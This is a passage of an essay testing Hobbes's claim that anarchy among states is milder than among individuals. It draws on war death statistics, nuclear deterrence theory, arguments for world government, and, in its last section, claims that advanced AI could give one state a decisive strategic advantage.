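Military spending may be the price of peace, as Hobbes thought, but on Kant's account each state's arms purchases make peace more expensive for all the others. The arms that uphold people's industry may therefore also consume what that industry produces. This is probably the most direct challenge to Hobbes's "thereby", since it applies even when the weapons prevent invasion.

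Yet Kant also thought rivalry did subjects some good. In 1786 he wrote that the fear of war makes rulers leave their people some freedom, because armies need money and people without freedom produce little of it. He believed China had lost its freedom because it had no powerful neighbour to fear. On this view, rulers depend on their subjects largely because they have rivals. Kant didn't think this dependence was enough to prevent wars, since a ruler who needn't consult anyone can start one lightly and go on holding banquets as before. He wanted war to require the consent of the citizens, who fight it and pay for it.

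### Counting the dead

Rolf tests Hobbes's claim with the political scientist Jack Levy's figures for soldiers' deaths, looking at wars in which one state tried to dominate Europe. Deaths rose from 342,000 in the Dutch War of 1672–78 to 680,000 in the Nine Years War and 1,251,000 in the War of the Spanish Succession. The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France killed 2,532,000 soldiers, the First World War 7,734,300 and the Second World War 12,948,300. The fighting also became more concentrated. The first three wars, all Louis XIV's, lasted 27 years in total, and the First World War lasted four. Rolf thinks this trend makes it understandable that Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, did not find relations between states intolerable.

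The rise is real, but these numbers exaggerate it. Rolf writes that deaths at least doubled from each war to the next, but the last increase was only about two-thirds. His totals for the world wars cover the whole world, and Europe alone had more than four times as many people in 1940 as in 1700. He counts only soldiers, because he found no reliable and consistent figures for civilians.

The starting date matters more than any of this. Rolf begins in 1648, the year the Thirty Years' War ended, and the seventeenth century looks mild only without that war, which was its worst. Levy's own list goes back further and records about 2.1 million soldiers' deaths in the war, six times as many as in the Dutch War.

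Historians have disagreed widely about how many people the German lands lost in the Thirty Years' War. Günther Franz estimated in 1940 that the countryside lost about 40 per cent of its people and the towns about a third. In the 1960s S. H. Steinberg argued that the total population had not fallen. Peter Wilson, in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), puts the deaths at around five million, or a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of mostly German states where most of the fighting took place. Few of them died in battle. Most died of hunger and disease, because armies ate the food and carried plague, typhus and dysentery from town to town.

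The table compares that war with the two world wars. The figures are rounded estimates of deaths from all causes connected with each war, including hunger and disease. The yearly rates are averages over the length of each war.

| Place and war | Population before | Deaths | Share of population | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Roman Empire, 1618–48 | 25 million | 4.5–8 million | 18–32% | 600–1,100 |
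| Germany, 1914–18 | 66 million | 2.4–2.8 million | about 4% | 850–1,000 |
| Poland, 1939–45 | 35 million | 5.5–6 million | 16–17% | 2,800–3,000 |
| Soviet Union, 1941–45 | 195 million | 26–27 million | 13–14% | 3,400–3,600 |
| Britain, 1939–45 | 48 million | 0.45 million | about 1% | 160 |
| World, 1939–45 | 2,300 million | 53–65 million | 2–3% | 380–470 |

The world total uses Rolf's range of 40 to 52 million civilian deaths, for which he gives no source. Other estimates of the total go as high as 80 million.

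As a share of the population, the Thirty Years' War was at least as deadly for the German lands as the Second World War was for Poland or the Soviet Union. The twentieth-century wars killed people much faster, and death rates differed greatly between countries. A person in Poland was about seventeen times as likely to die in the Second World War as a person in Britain, though both countries were at war with Germany from the same week.

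Testing Hobbes's claim also requires an estimate of violence without government. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker collected estimates for 27 stateless societies described by anthropologists and found that war killed an average of about 524 people per 100,000 each year. At 21 archaeological sites, violence accounted for about 15 per cent of deaths. Pinker puts Germany's average rate of war deaths over the twentieth century, including both world wars, at about 140 per 100,000 a year.

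Other anthropologists dispute these figures. In *Pinker's List* (2013), Brian Ferguson objects that the archaeological sites are an unusually violent selection, that one of them appears twice, and that some contain only one violent death. In a *Science* article the same year, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. A lone killer committed more than half of them, and most arose from private quarrels or similar disputes, so they would hardly count as war. Many of the societies that anthropologists have studied had also already been exposed to colonists, traders and imported weapons, which may have made them more violent.

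Fry and Söderberg's objection helps Rousseau less than it may seem to, because Hobbes was talking about people killing each other over quarrels, whether or not anybody called it war. Ferguson's objection is more damaging, because an average of the most violent cases shows very little about the rest. The averages also hide a lot of variation. For two peoples known for being peaceful, the Semai of Malaysia and the !Kung of southern Africa, Pinker gives killing rates of roughly 30 to 40 per 100,000 a year, well below Germany's average for the century.

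Judged by deaths alone, Hobbes's comparison probably holds for most people over most long periods, though not against the most peaceful foragers. It plainly failed for people in Warsaw or Leningrad in the early 1940s. People without a state usually have kin, elders and customs to restrain them, so they are probably better off than the isolated individuals Hobbes had in mind. Death rates also don't show whether people behind the frontier could go on working and keep the proceeds, which is what Hobbes promises them in his sentence.

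### Subjects' work as a weapon and a target

Hobbes could assume that people who weren't soldiers would mostly be left to get on with their work. In August 1793 the revolutionary government of France issued a decree that gave everybody a part in the war. Young men were to fight, married men to forge weapons and carry supplies, women to sew tents and clothes and serve in hospitals, and children to turn old linen into bandages. Most of the large continental powers came to rely on conscription during the nineteenth century, and the First World War put more than 60 million men into uniform.

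Conscription made rulers more dependent on ordinary people than Hobbes's kings had been. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to most women over thirty, in 1918. It would have been hard to keep refusing it to soldiers who had spent years in the trenches. But if a country's strength lay in its farms and factories, an enemy had good reason to attack the people who worked in them.

Rousseau's idea that war is a relation between states had seemed to rule this out. Vaughan, introducing *A Lasting Peace* in the middle of the First World War, says the idea requires armies to spare civilians' lives and property. He thinks this principle had won universal acceptance before 1914, and accuses Germany of violating it at every point. Yet he allows an exception, saying it is perfectly certain that no country at war will let food reach the enemy if it can stop the supply.

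Britain was blockading Germany as Vaughan wrote. At the end of the war the German authorities put the resulting civilian deaths at about 763,000, and a later study put them at 424,000. Vaughan's small exception thus covered several hundred thousand deaths, all of people away from the fighting, while their own army was still holding the front.

Aircraft then made it possible to attack workers directly, because garrisons on the frontier could not stop bombers. In February 1942 the British Air Ministry told its bomber force to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Estimates of civilians killed by bombing in Germany range from about 350,000 to 600,000. German bombing had killed tens of thousands in Britain. On a single night in March 1945, American bombers burned down a large part of Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people.

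Germany's output of weapons roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, although the bombers' commanders had hoped to cut it. But Hobbes thought people work because they expect to enjoy the results, and in these years they mostly couldn't. By the estimates in Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the war took more than half of national income in Britain and the Soviet Union in 1943, and about 70 per cent in Germany. People kept working out of patriotism, for wages they had little to spend on, or because they were forced to. Kant's complaint that arms consume the work they protect was hard to deny by then, although for the British and the Soviets the likely alternative was German rule.

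In eastern Europe that alternative was far worse than the conquests Hobbes described. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, German officials planned to seize Soviet grain and expected tens of millions of people to starve. They wanted land for settlers and had little use for most of its inhabitants, much as colonizers did in the colonies Hobbes wrote about. By February 1942 about two million Soviet soldiers had died in German captivity, most from hunger, disease, cold or shooting.

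Germany then ran short of workers and began trying to keep more of its prisoners alive. By the summer of 1944 more than seven million foreigners were working there, most of them against their will. Hobbes would predict roughly this of a conqueror who discovers that he needs people's labor.

But being needed didn't always save people. Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, including skilled workers whom German factories and army offices had asked to keep. Hobbes's reasons for expecting mercy apply to conquerors who want power and wealth, but not to one who wants to destroy a people and will accept a loss to do it.

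### How often defeat was final

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Of the roughly two hundred states that existed at some time between 1816 and the end of the twentieth century, about a third died, most of them by force. States lying between two rivals were in the most danger, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Violent state deaths have become very rare since 1945.

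Defeat was therefore final much more often than Clausewitz's remark suggests. He came from a large state, and large states did recover. Rolf's history also concentrates on Europe's great powers. Around 1700 France had as many people as England, the Habsburg Empire and Prussia put together, and its army outnumbered those of its five main rivals combined. Louis XIV still failed to master Europe, as did Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. A coalition beat each of them, which Rolf compares to Hobbes's point that weak men can kill a strong one if they join forces.

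Coalitions could thus provide the rough parity that single states lacked, but they were slow to form. After 1792 several governments left the fighting to others, hoping to avoid the burden. By Rolf's account, Prussia dropped out in 1795, Austria in 1797 and Russia in 1799, and all the great powers combined against Napoleon only after he had invaded Russia in 1812. Because of this delay, their subjects lived through two decades of intermittent war.

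Coalitions did not save every state. Prussia, Russia and Austria cooperated to divide Poland among themselves, and by 1795 none of it was left. In the nineteenth century European empires took over states across Africa and Asia, few of which found a strong ally. Some states that lost their independence later regained it. Norway and the Netherlands did so in 1945, after five years of German occupation, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had to wait until 1991.

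The fate of a state is a poor guide to the fate of its people. Prussia annexed the kingdom of Hanover in 1866, and most Hanoverians went on ploughing and trading under a different king. The Soviet Union won the Second World War but lost some 27 million people. Hobbes was right to consider the two fates separately, but he may have been wrong to expect that the people would usually fare better than the state.

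### The five conditions in 1945

Protection had suffered most by the summer of 1945, when most people in the cities of Germany and Japan, and in the fought-over parts of Poland and the Soviet Union, had little reason to expect to keep what they made. By Hobbes's own standard, the mildness claim had been false there for some time. It was still true in North America, in neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, and more or less in Britain. Distance, water or luck had protected these places, while a large army at the frontier had not been enough to protect a population.

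Most people could still survive defeat, but their chances depended heavily on the victor. In occupied Poland, Germany had killed millions of people and forced many others into slave labor. When Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally, the occupying powers did not exterminate or enslave the defeated populations. About twelve million Germans lost their homes in eastern Europe, and many died on the way west. Within ten years, though, Japan and the western part of Germany were governing themselves again.

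Rulers of small countries had much less time to respond than before. Denmark gave in within hours of the German attack in April 1940, and France asked for terms less than six weeks after Germany invaded it in May. Large countries could still absorb a first blow. The Soviet Union lost enormous armies in 1941, moved more than 1,500 factories east, out of German reach, and recovered. War still consisted of successive blows, as Clausewitz had said, though they were now faster and heavier.

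Parity among the great powers had also survived, in the sense that a coalition could still defeat the strongest aggressor, but it looked less secure afterwards. By 1950, according to figures Rolf takes from the historian Paul Kennedy, the United States was producing more than the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Italy combined.

Only the last condition was clearly stronger in 1945 than it had been in 1651. Governments needed millions of soldiers and factory workers to fight a major war, and machines could not yet replace them. This gave most rulers a strong reason to keep their people alive, fed and reasonably loyal. It also gave enemy governments an equally strong reason to bomb those people. Nor did it guarantee that rulers would treat their own people decently. Stalin's government let millions of peasants starve in the early 1930s while it was building the factories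 that later supplied its army.

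## Nuclear weapons and the mildness claim, 1945 to 2026

An American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb on 6 August 1945, and another destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. By the end of the year the two bombs had killed at least 110,000 people, and perhaps 200,000. The fire raid on Tokyo that March had been about as deadly as either bomb, but it had taken some 300 aircraft. Many people concluded that a state could now be destroyed almost as easily as a person could be killed. If so, the best reason for thinking anarchy milder among states than among individuals no longer held, and states needed a common power as badly as Hobbes's individuals did.

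Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, calls this line of thought nuclear one-worldism. Albert Einstein was one of the first to hold it. Rolf quotes a 1946 passage in which Einstein says that people can feel safe only if a supranational organisation, with military forces that it alone controls, prevents states from making war.

### Russell's ultimatum

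The British philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded, more alarmingly, that the United States should use its monopoly of the bomb while it lasted. Lippincott shows in *Russell's leviathan* that the thinking behind this predated the bomb. Since 1916 Russell had wanted an international government strong enough to overwhelm any country, and in *Power* (1938) he predicted that it would probably begin as the despotism of one nation. He found this acceptable because he expected people to tame their rulers once they no longer feared war. In his *History of Western Philosophy* (1945) he wrote that Hobbes's arguments for government, so far as they are valid, apply equally to international government.

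In September 1945 Russell wrote that the Americans could insist that every country except their own and its close allies disarm. If this took "one or two wars", he wrote, they would be short and the Americans would win. In a private letter that month he said that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, though he "should not dream of advocating" it. By December 1947 he was publicly recommending an ultimatum in which a powerful alliance would invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and go to war if it refused. He thought the Soviets would probably give way.

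He also worked out what would happen if they didn't. Lippincott reports that Russell came to expect about 500 million deaths and a setback of five centuries for European civilisation, and that he still thought the war worth fighting. The deaths would have amounted to about a fifth of the world's population, roughly eight times the death toll of the Second World War. His calculation makes sense only if a later war was almost certain and would be much worse, and Russell did believe something like this. As early as November 1945 he had told the House of Lords that a far more powerful hydrogen bomb was coming.

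Hobbes's theory allows for a common power that begins this way, since a conqueror who spares the defeated becomes their sovereign. Bull notes that the theory also gives people no good reason to resist a universal monarch who can protect them. But Hobbes's individuals submit to escape a misery they are already in, whereas Russell was willing to inflict misery on hundreds of millions of people to prevent one he was only predicting. He also seems to have misjudged both the Soviets and the Americans. The historian Royden Harrison, whom Lippincott quotes, thought it absurd to expect the Soviet Union to submit when it had just lost 20 million people defending its independence. The Americans had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947, according to records they released decades later, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe while they were dropping them.

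The American government had already tried to bring nuclear weapons under international control by agreement. Social Europe's *Kant, Einstein and ‘perpetual peace’* describes the plan that Bernard Baruch, a financier who advised the government, helped to develop in 1946. An authority within the United Nations would take over all nuclear weapons and the materials for making them, and would inspect the sites where they were produced. The Soviet Union refused. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the inspections were working, but the Soviets wanted it to give them up first. Hobbes's individuals face the same difficulty when they try to make a covenant with no power to enforce it.

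The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and Russell dropped the idea of an ultimatum. *Russell’s view of life without world government* quotes him in 1952 still saying that only a world government with a monopoly of the most serious weapons could make peace secure. But he no longer thought one country could impose such a government, and he spent much of the rest of his life campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

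### Morgenthau's turn

Hans Morgenthau is a more surprising convert, because he was the leading realist of his generation and had made his name by warning against schemes to abolish power politics. Rolf shows that in 1954 Morgenthau wrote that peace between nations could be as secure as peace within them only when nations had surrendered their most destructive weapons to a higher authority. In 1952 the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By 1960 Morgenthau thought that no state could protect its citizens from an all-out nuclear attack, and that governments should therefore "make themselves superfluous" as guardians of their frontiers by handing their nuclear weapons to a common agency. Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) finds that the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, another prominent realist, reached much the same conclusion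 at about the same time.

Grewal dismisses Morgenthau's shift as "ersatz Hobbesianism" because Hobbes never proposed a global sovereign. That is a fair point about Hobbes, but it does little to weaken Morgenthau's argument. Hobbes could leave sovereigns without a common power because he thought they protected their subjects, and Morgenthau denied that they still could. If Morgenthau was right, the mildness claim is false and Hobbes's own reasoning supports Morgenthau's conclusion.

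Morgenthau believed that a world state was necessary but, for the time being, impossible. He thought that people would first have to feel they belonged to a world community, and that only patient diplomacy between the existing states could gradually create that community.

### Bull's question

Howard Warrender, in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1957), and David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), asked whether nuclear weapons were making states equally vulnerable, as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature. Gauthier also compared the state of nature to the problem of disarmament, in which each of two countries is safer with weapons whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither had any.

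Bull gives the fullest answer. He thinks states have differed from persons in two ways. They have been less vulnerable, as Spinoza and Clausewitz had argued, because no single blow could kill a state. They have also been unequally vulnerable. Great powers have been safer than small ones, and islands have often been safer than countries with land frontiers. Canada, which people between the world wars called a "fireproof house", was safer than Belgium.

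He then asks whether nuclear weapons have removed both differences. A nuclear war could be the single, instantaneous blow that Clausewitz had ruled out, and its results could be absolute, because it could destroy a whole people as well as their state. If enough countries got the bomb, the weak could destroy the strong, as they can in the state of nature.

Bull thought that nuclear weapons had not made states equal by 1981, and that they might never do so. Equality would require every state to be able to destroy every other instantly, and the few new nuclear powers were still far from equal to the old ones. States remain unequal today, since nine have nuclear weapons and more than 180 don't.

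Bull says people widely believed that the nuclear powers' new vulnerability was itself a guarantee of peace, which made international anarchy more tolerable than before. Fear of death had frozen these powers in the posture of gladiators, but they had also learned some restraint from it. They had improvised what Hobbes would have called articles of peace, such as arms control agreements, crisis management, and an understanding of which regions each would leave alone. Rolf presents the optimistic view as Bull's own, but Bull reports it as a common opinion and later says that hopes for peace rest on deterrence "precariously".

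### How nuclear deterrence works

Suppose one country is considering destroying another. Its intended victim keeps some nuclear weapons where a surprise attack can't reach them, usually on submarines, and makes it known that it would retaliate with them. If *G* is the attacker's gain, *L* its loss from retaliation, and *p* the chance of retaliation, attacking makes sense only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. Nuclear weapons make *L* enormous. If *L* is a hundred times *G*, even a 2% chance of retaliation makes the attack a bad bet.

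If both countries have such weapons, neither can make itself safer by striking first, and each knows this is true of the other. That removes the distrust, or diffidence, that leads Hobbes's individuals to attack first. But the distrust returns if the weapons are easy to destroy. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that bombers parked on a few known airfields would tempt an enemy to attack them and their owner to use them before they were lost.

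The philosopher Marshall Cohen, whom Rolf quotes, points out that nuclear states can kill each other, as Hobbes's individuals can, but can also retaliate after they have been hit. A submarine crew can fire its missiles after its country has been destroyed, whereas a man killed in his sleep can't strike back. Equal vulnerability therefore has different effects on states and individuals.

Nuclear weapons also make rough parity less important. Hobbes thought a visible advantage would tempt the stronger side to attack, but having more warheads does little for a country that would still lose its cities. France has kept only a few hundred warheads, while the Soviet Union and later Russia have had thousands.

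Deterrence needs more than well-hidden weapons. Someone with the authority to order retaliation must survive the attack and be able to reach the crews. The victim must know who attacked it. Rulers must care about what they would lose, control their own forces, and be able to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Some of these needs conflict, because missiles that can be launched within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground but more likely to be launched by mistake. Deterrence also depends on technology that can change. Anything that exposed the submarines, as some strategists fear AI might, would give both sides a reason to strike first.

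Terrorists may not meet these conditions. Rolf argues that threats of retaliation mean little to people who have no territory and are willing to die. A state might also secretly give them a weapon, hoping nobody could trace it. Rolf compares this to Hobbes's remark that the weak can kill the strong by "secret machination". But no terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, and a state that supplied one would risk destruction if it were found out.

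### The threat behind the peace

Readiness to strike back deters attack, but retaliation achieves very little once deterrence has failed. A government whose cities are already in ruins has no good reason to destroy another country's. *The Logic of Deterrence* (Kenny, 1985) quotes a British government pamphlet that defended the country's nuclear weapons while calling talk of fighting a nuclear war "dangerous nonsense".

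In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate, and whose enemy would probably detect a bluff. Retaliating would be plainly wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Yet sincerely intending to retaliate would very likely prevent the attack. Kavka draws the paradoxical conclusion that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He adds that fully rational and good people could not form such an intention, because they would know that they would have decisive reasons not to act on it.

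Kenny thinks deterrence is immoral because it requires everyone in the chain of command to be willing to commit mass murder. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, replies with the example of a Retaliation Machine that is certain to strike back. If building the machine cuts the chance of an attack from 90% to 10%, and a war would kill about as many people with it as without it, expected deaths fall by eight-ninths. Lackey objects that Kenny compares how bad the worst outcomes are but neglects how likely they are.

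Lackey is right about this, but with the odds in his example, deterrence saves lives on average only if retaliation makes a war less than nine times as deadly. If retaliation turned a terrible war into the end of humanity, deterrence could cause more deaths on average than it prevents.

In practice, governments can partly avoid Kavka's paradox by leaving open whether they would retaliate. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. An enemy can't rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. Because the loss would be so large, that uncertainty is probably enough to deter an attack.

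Nuclear weapons change how a sovereign's armed posture upholds its subjects' industry, the link Hobbes made with the word "thereby". His forts and garrisons protected the people behind them by keeping enemies out. Nuclear missiles can't do that, and no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country no longer has to defeat an enemy's army before it can do its worst to the enemy's people. The armed posture still upholds subjects' industry, but only by making foreign rulers afraid to attack, and if that fails once, subjects have no second line of defence.

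Nuclear weapons may also weaken a ruler's dependence on subjects. Hobbes thought no king could be secure if his people were poor. North Korea suffered a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It is still one of the world's poorest countries, but its government is probably safer from invasion than before the test.

### The argument for world government

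Kavka's *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) gives the reasoning of Russell, Morgenthau and others a name, the Nuclear World Government Argument. It takes over Hobbes's claim that individuals need a sovereign to be secure from one another and to prosper by cooperating, and holds that in a nuclear world the same is true of states. Set out in full, the argument seems to need five premises:

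1. Individuals without a common power are neither secure nor prosperous.
2. Nuclear weapons put states in the same position as those individuals.
3. Nothing short of a world government would make states secure.
4. People would be safer under a world government, and the price would be worth paying.
5. States could set one up without causing the disaster they wanted to avoid.

Someone who agrees with Locke about the state of nature will doubt the first premise. The second is only half true, because a state can be destroyed as easily as a person can be killed but, unlike a person, can retaliate afterwards. The argument is also hard to reconcile with postwar prosperity. World income per person has more than quadrupled since 1950, and people in Moscow and New York kept building houses and saving for old age while missiles were aimed at them.

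The third premise ignores some options. States might disarm together, or keep deterring each other while reducing the risk of accidents. Cheneval proposes supranational control over nuclear weapons rather than a comprehensive world government. That would be a smaller step, but an authority able to take nuclear weapons from a great power would itself need considerable power.

Whether a world government would be safer is hard to judge. It would need weapons to enforce its decisions, and a civil war over who controlled them could be as destructive as a war between states. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would turn into a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Its subjects would also have no foreign country to escape to.

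The fifth premise is probably the weakest. Russell's route to world government involved a war, and the failure of the Baruch plan shows how hard agreement was even when only one country had the bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* groups objections by whether they question its feasibility, desirability or necessity, and the nuclear version of the argument faces all three kinds.

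Kavka considered world government unrealistic, and he opposed unilateral nuclear disarmament because of the Soviet threat. He thought mutual disarmament was the only promising long-term alternative, and he was willing to accept deterrence in the meantime if governments were making a genuine effort to disarm together.

The historian Campbell Craig, writing in 2019, thinks the danger would remain under halfway measures such as keeping the existing arsenals while stopping other countries from getting the bomb, or persuading people that using nuclear weapons is so abhorrent and absurd that nobody would consider it. In his view, only a world state would solve the problem. His reason, given in an earlier book that Rolf quotes, is that it is "utopian and ahistorical" to predict that deterrence will never fail.

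### Peace or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War ended in 1953. Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist, credited nuclear weapons. According to an essay from E-International Relations, he held that the fear of nuclear war is so overwhelming that it prevents war between countries that have the bomb. Rolf notes that Waltz went on to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world more peaceful, and that he applied this argument to Iran in 2012.

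Waltz's rule has exceptions. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged missile and air strikes for four days in May 2025. Both conflicts stayed small, perhaps because of the weapons. The long peace between the great powers also has other possible causes, including memories of the world wars, growing trade, and the fact that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union badly wanted the other's territory.

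The peace also held for only some subjects. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people in countries that had no nuclear weapons and where the great powers backed opposite sides. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2022. Russia's nuclear weapons are one reason no other country has sent an army to help Ukraine.

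Luck may also explain some of the peace. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into an American warning computer, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

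People draw opposite conclusions from these cases. Somebody stopped the process every time, so the safeguards may be better than they look. But in at least two cases the safeguard was the judgement of one tired man who had very little time to think. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less.

Small yearly risks add up to large ones. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding war for a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one war in that time is about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other risks, along with the chance of going as long without nuclear war as the world has since 1949, when a second country got the bomb.

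| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 100 years | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 63% | 46% |
| 3% | 95% | 10% |
| 5% | 99% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1% and 0.1%, because 77 years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the lower figure. Over the next century, a constant yearly risk of 1% would mean about a 63% chance of nuclear war, compared with about 10% at a yearly risk of 0.1%.

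Craig's claim that deterrence must eventually fail is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, but not necessarily if the risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every twenty years, the total chance of failure would be only about 25%, however long the world lasted. So it matters a great deal whether governments are making deterrence safer.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the mildness claim. If a nuclear war would kill half the people in a country that took part, a yearly risk of 1% means an average of 500 deaths per 100,000 people each year, including years without nuclear war. This is close to the 524 that Pinker gives for war in stateless societies, a figure his critics consider too high. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the average is 50, and the comparison easily favours states.

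The figure of half may be too low. Kavka already mentions ash and dust blocking out the sun. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests for years, and that famine after a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Some scientists think much less smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. If the war killed everyone, no one would be left to submit to a victor, so the survivable defeat that Hobbes relied on would be impossible.

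The danger of nuclear war can grow without causing the misery Hobbes described, because people who don't expect a war keep working as usual, however likely it is.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the total at about 12,200 at the start of 2025, nearly 90% of them Russian or American. About 2,100 were on missiles kept at high alert. China had about 600 warheads and was adding roughly 100 a year. France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had the rest.

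Most of the fall came around the end of the Cold War, when the two largest powers trusted each other more than they do now. Many of the articles of peace that Bull had in mind have since gone. The treaty banning American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, allowed each 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

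The growth of China's arsenal makes a new treaty harder to negotiate. Two countries can agree to have equal arsenals, but if each of three insists on matching the other two combined, no set of numbers will satisfy them all. None needs to match the others to deter them, since a few hundred warheads that would survive an attack can destroy any country's main cities. But governments have seldom settled for that, and if they don't now, the yearly risk is more likely to rise than to fall.

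### Testing claims that a technology ends the difference

Russell, Einstein and Morgenthau were right that nuclear weapons could destroy any state and that no army could prevent it, but wrong that states therefore had to unite quickly or perish. They paid too little attention to how the bomb strengthened retaliation, which gave states a new way to protect themselves just as defence stopped working. Anyone who argues that a later technology has made states as insecure as individuals needs to examine each of the five conditions and ask whether the technology provides a substitute for whatever it destroys.

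How governments behaved is weak evidence of how much danger they were in. They might have declined to set up a world government because deterrence made it unnecessary, or because they couldn't trust each other enough to escape a danger they all recognised. The absence of war is also weak evidence, as the table shows.

It is more useful to look at what deterrence depends on. Inspectors and engineers can find out, without waiting for a war, whether weapons would survive an attack, how many minutes a ruler would have to decide, and how often warning systems give false alarms. Russell's proposal shows why this is worth doing. He was sure that the time for action was running out, but the war he wanted to prevent has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet test.

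## AI and decisive victory, 2014 to 2026

Hobbes thought a conspicuous advantage would tempt the stronger state to attack, and nuclear deterrence has made such an advantage harder to get. Advanced AI might make it easier again by helping one state disarm the others or grow so much richer than them that no coalition could resist it.

The usual term for such a lead, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) quotes Bostrom's definition, a lead sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A state with this advantage could overpower all the others combined. No state has ever been able to do that, not even the United States in the four years when it alone had atomic bombs.

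### From Bostrom to Washington

Bostrom was writing about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, turned the idea into advice for the American government. In one of his essays, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he predicted that once AI could do most intellectual work about as well as people can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), hundreds of millions of copies could do ten years of research on algorithms in a year or less. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after, and thought that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

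Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote this line and identify two conditions that would have to hold for it to be right. AI would have to increase a state's military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with it. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. North Korea's nuclear weapons might still deter an invasion by a state that met only the first condition, even if that state were years ahead of everyone else.

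Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But better weapons alone would probably not have been enough for the conquistadors. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

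In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that this had not yet influenced policy much. Most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require racing to superintelligence. The rhetoric has grown stronger since then. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan does not define winning. Selling the most chips and software would make a country richer, but it would not by itself let that country overpower everyone else.

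States' belief that they are in a race can affect what they do even if it is mistaken. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. He thinks stability between states depends less on how fast AI advances than on how fast leaders expect it to. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly links governments' beliefs about AI progress to the risks they will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces. A leader who expects a rival to win everything also has a motive for preventive war.

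### Whether China is racing

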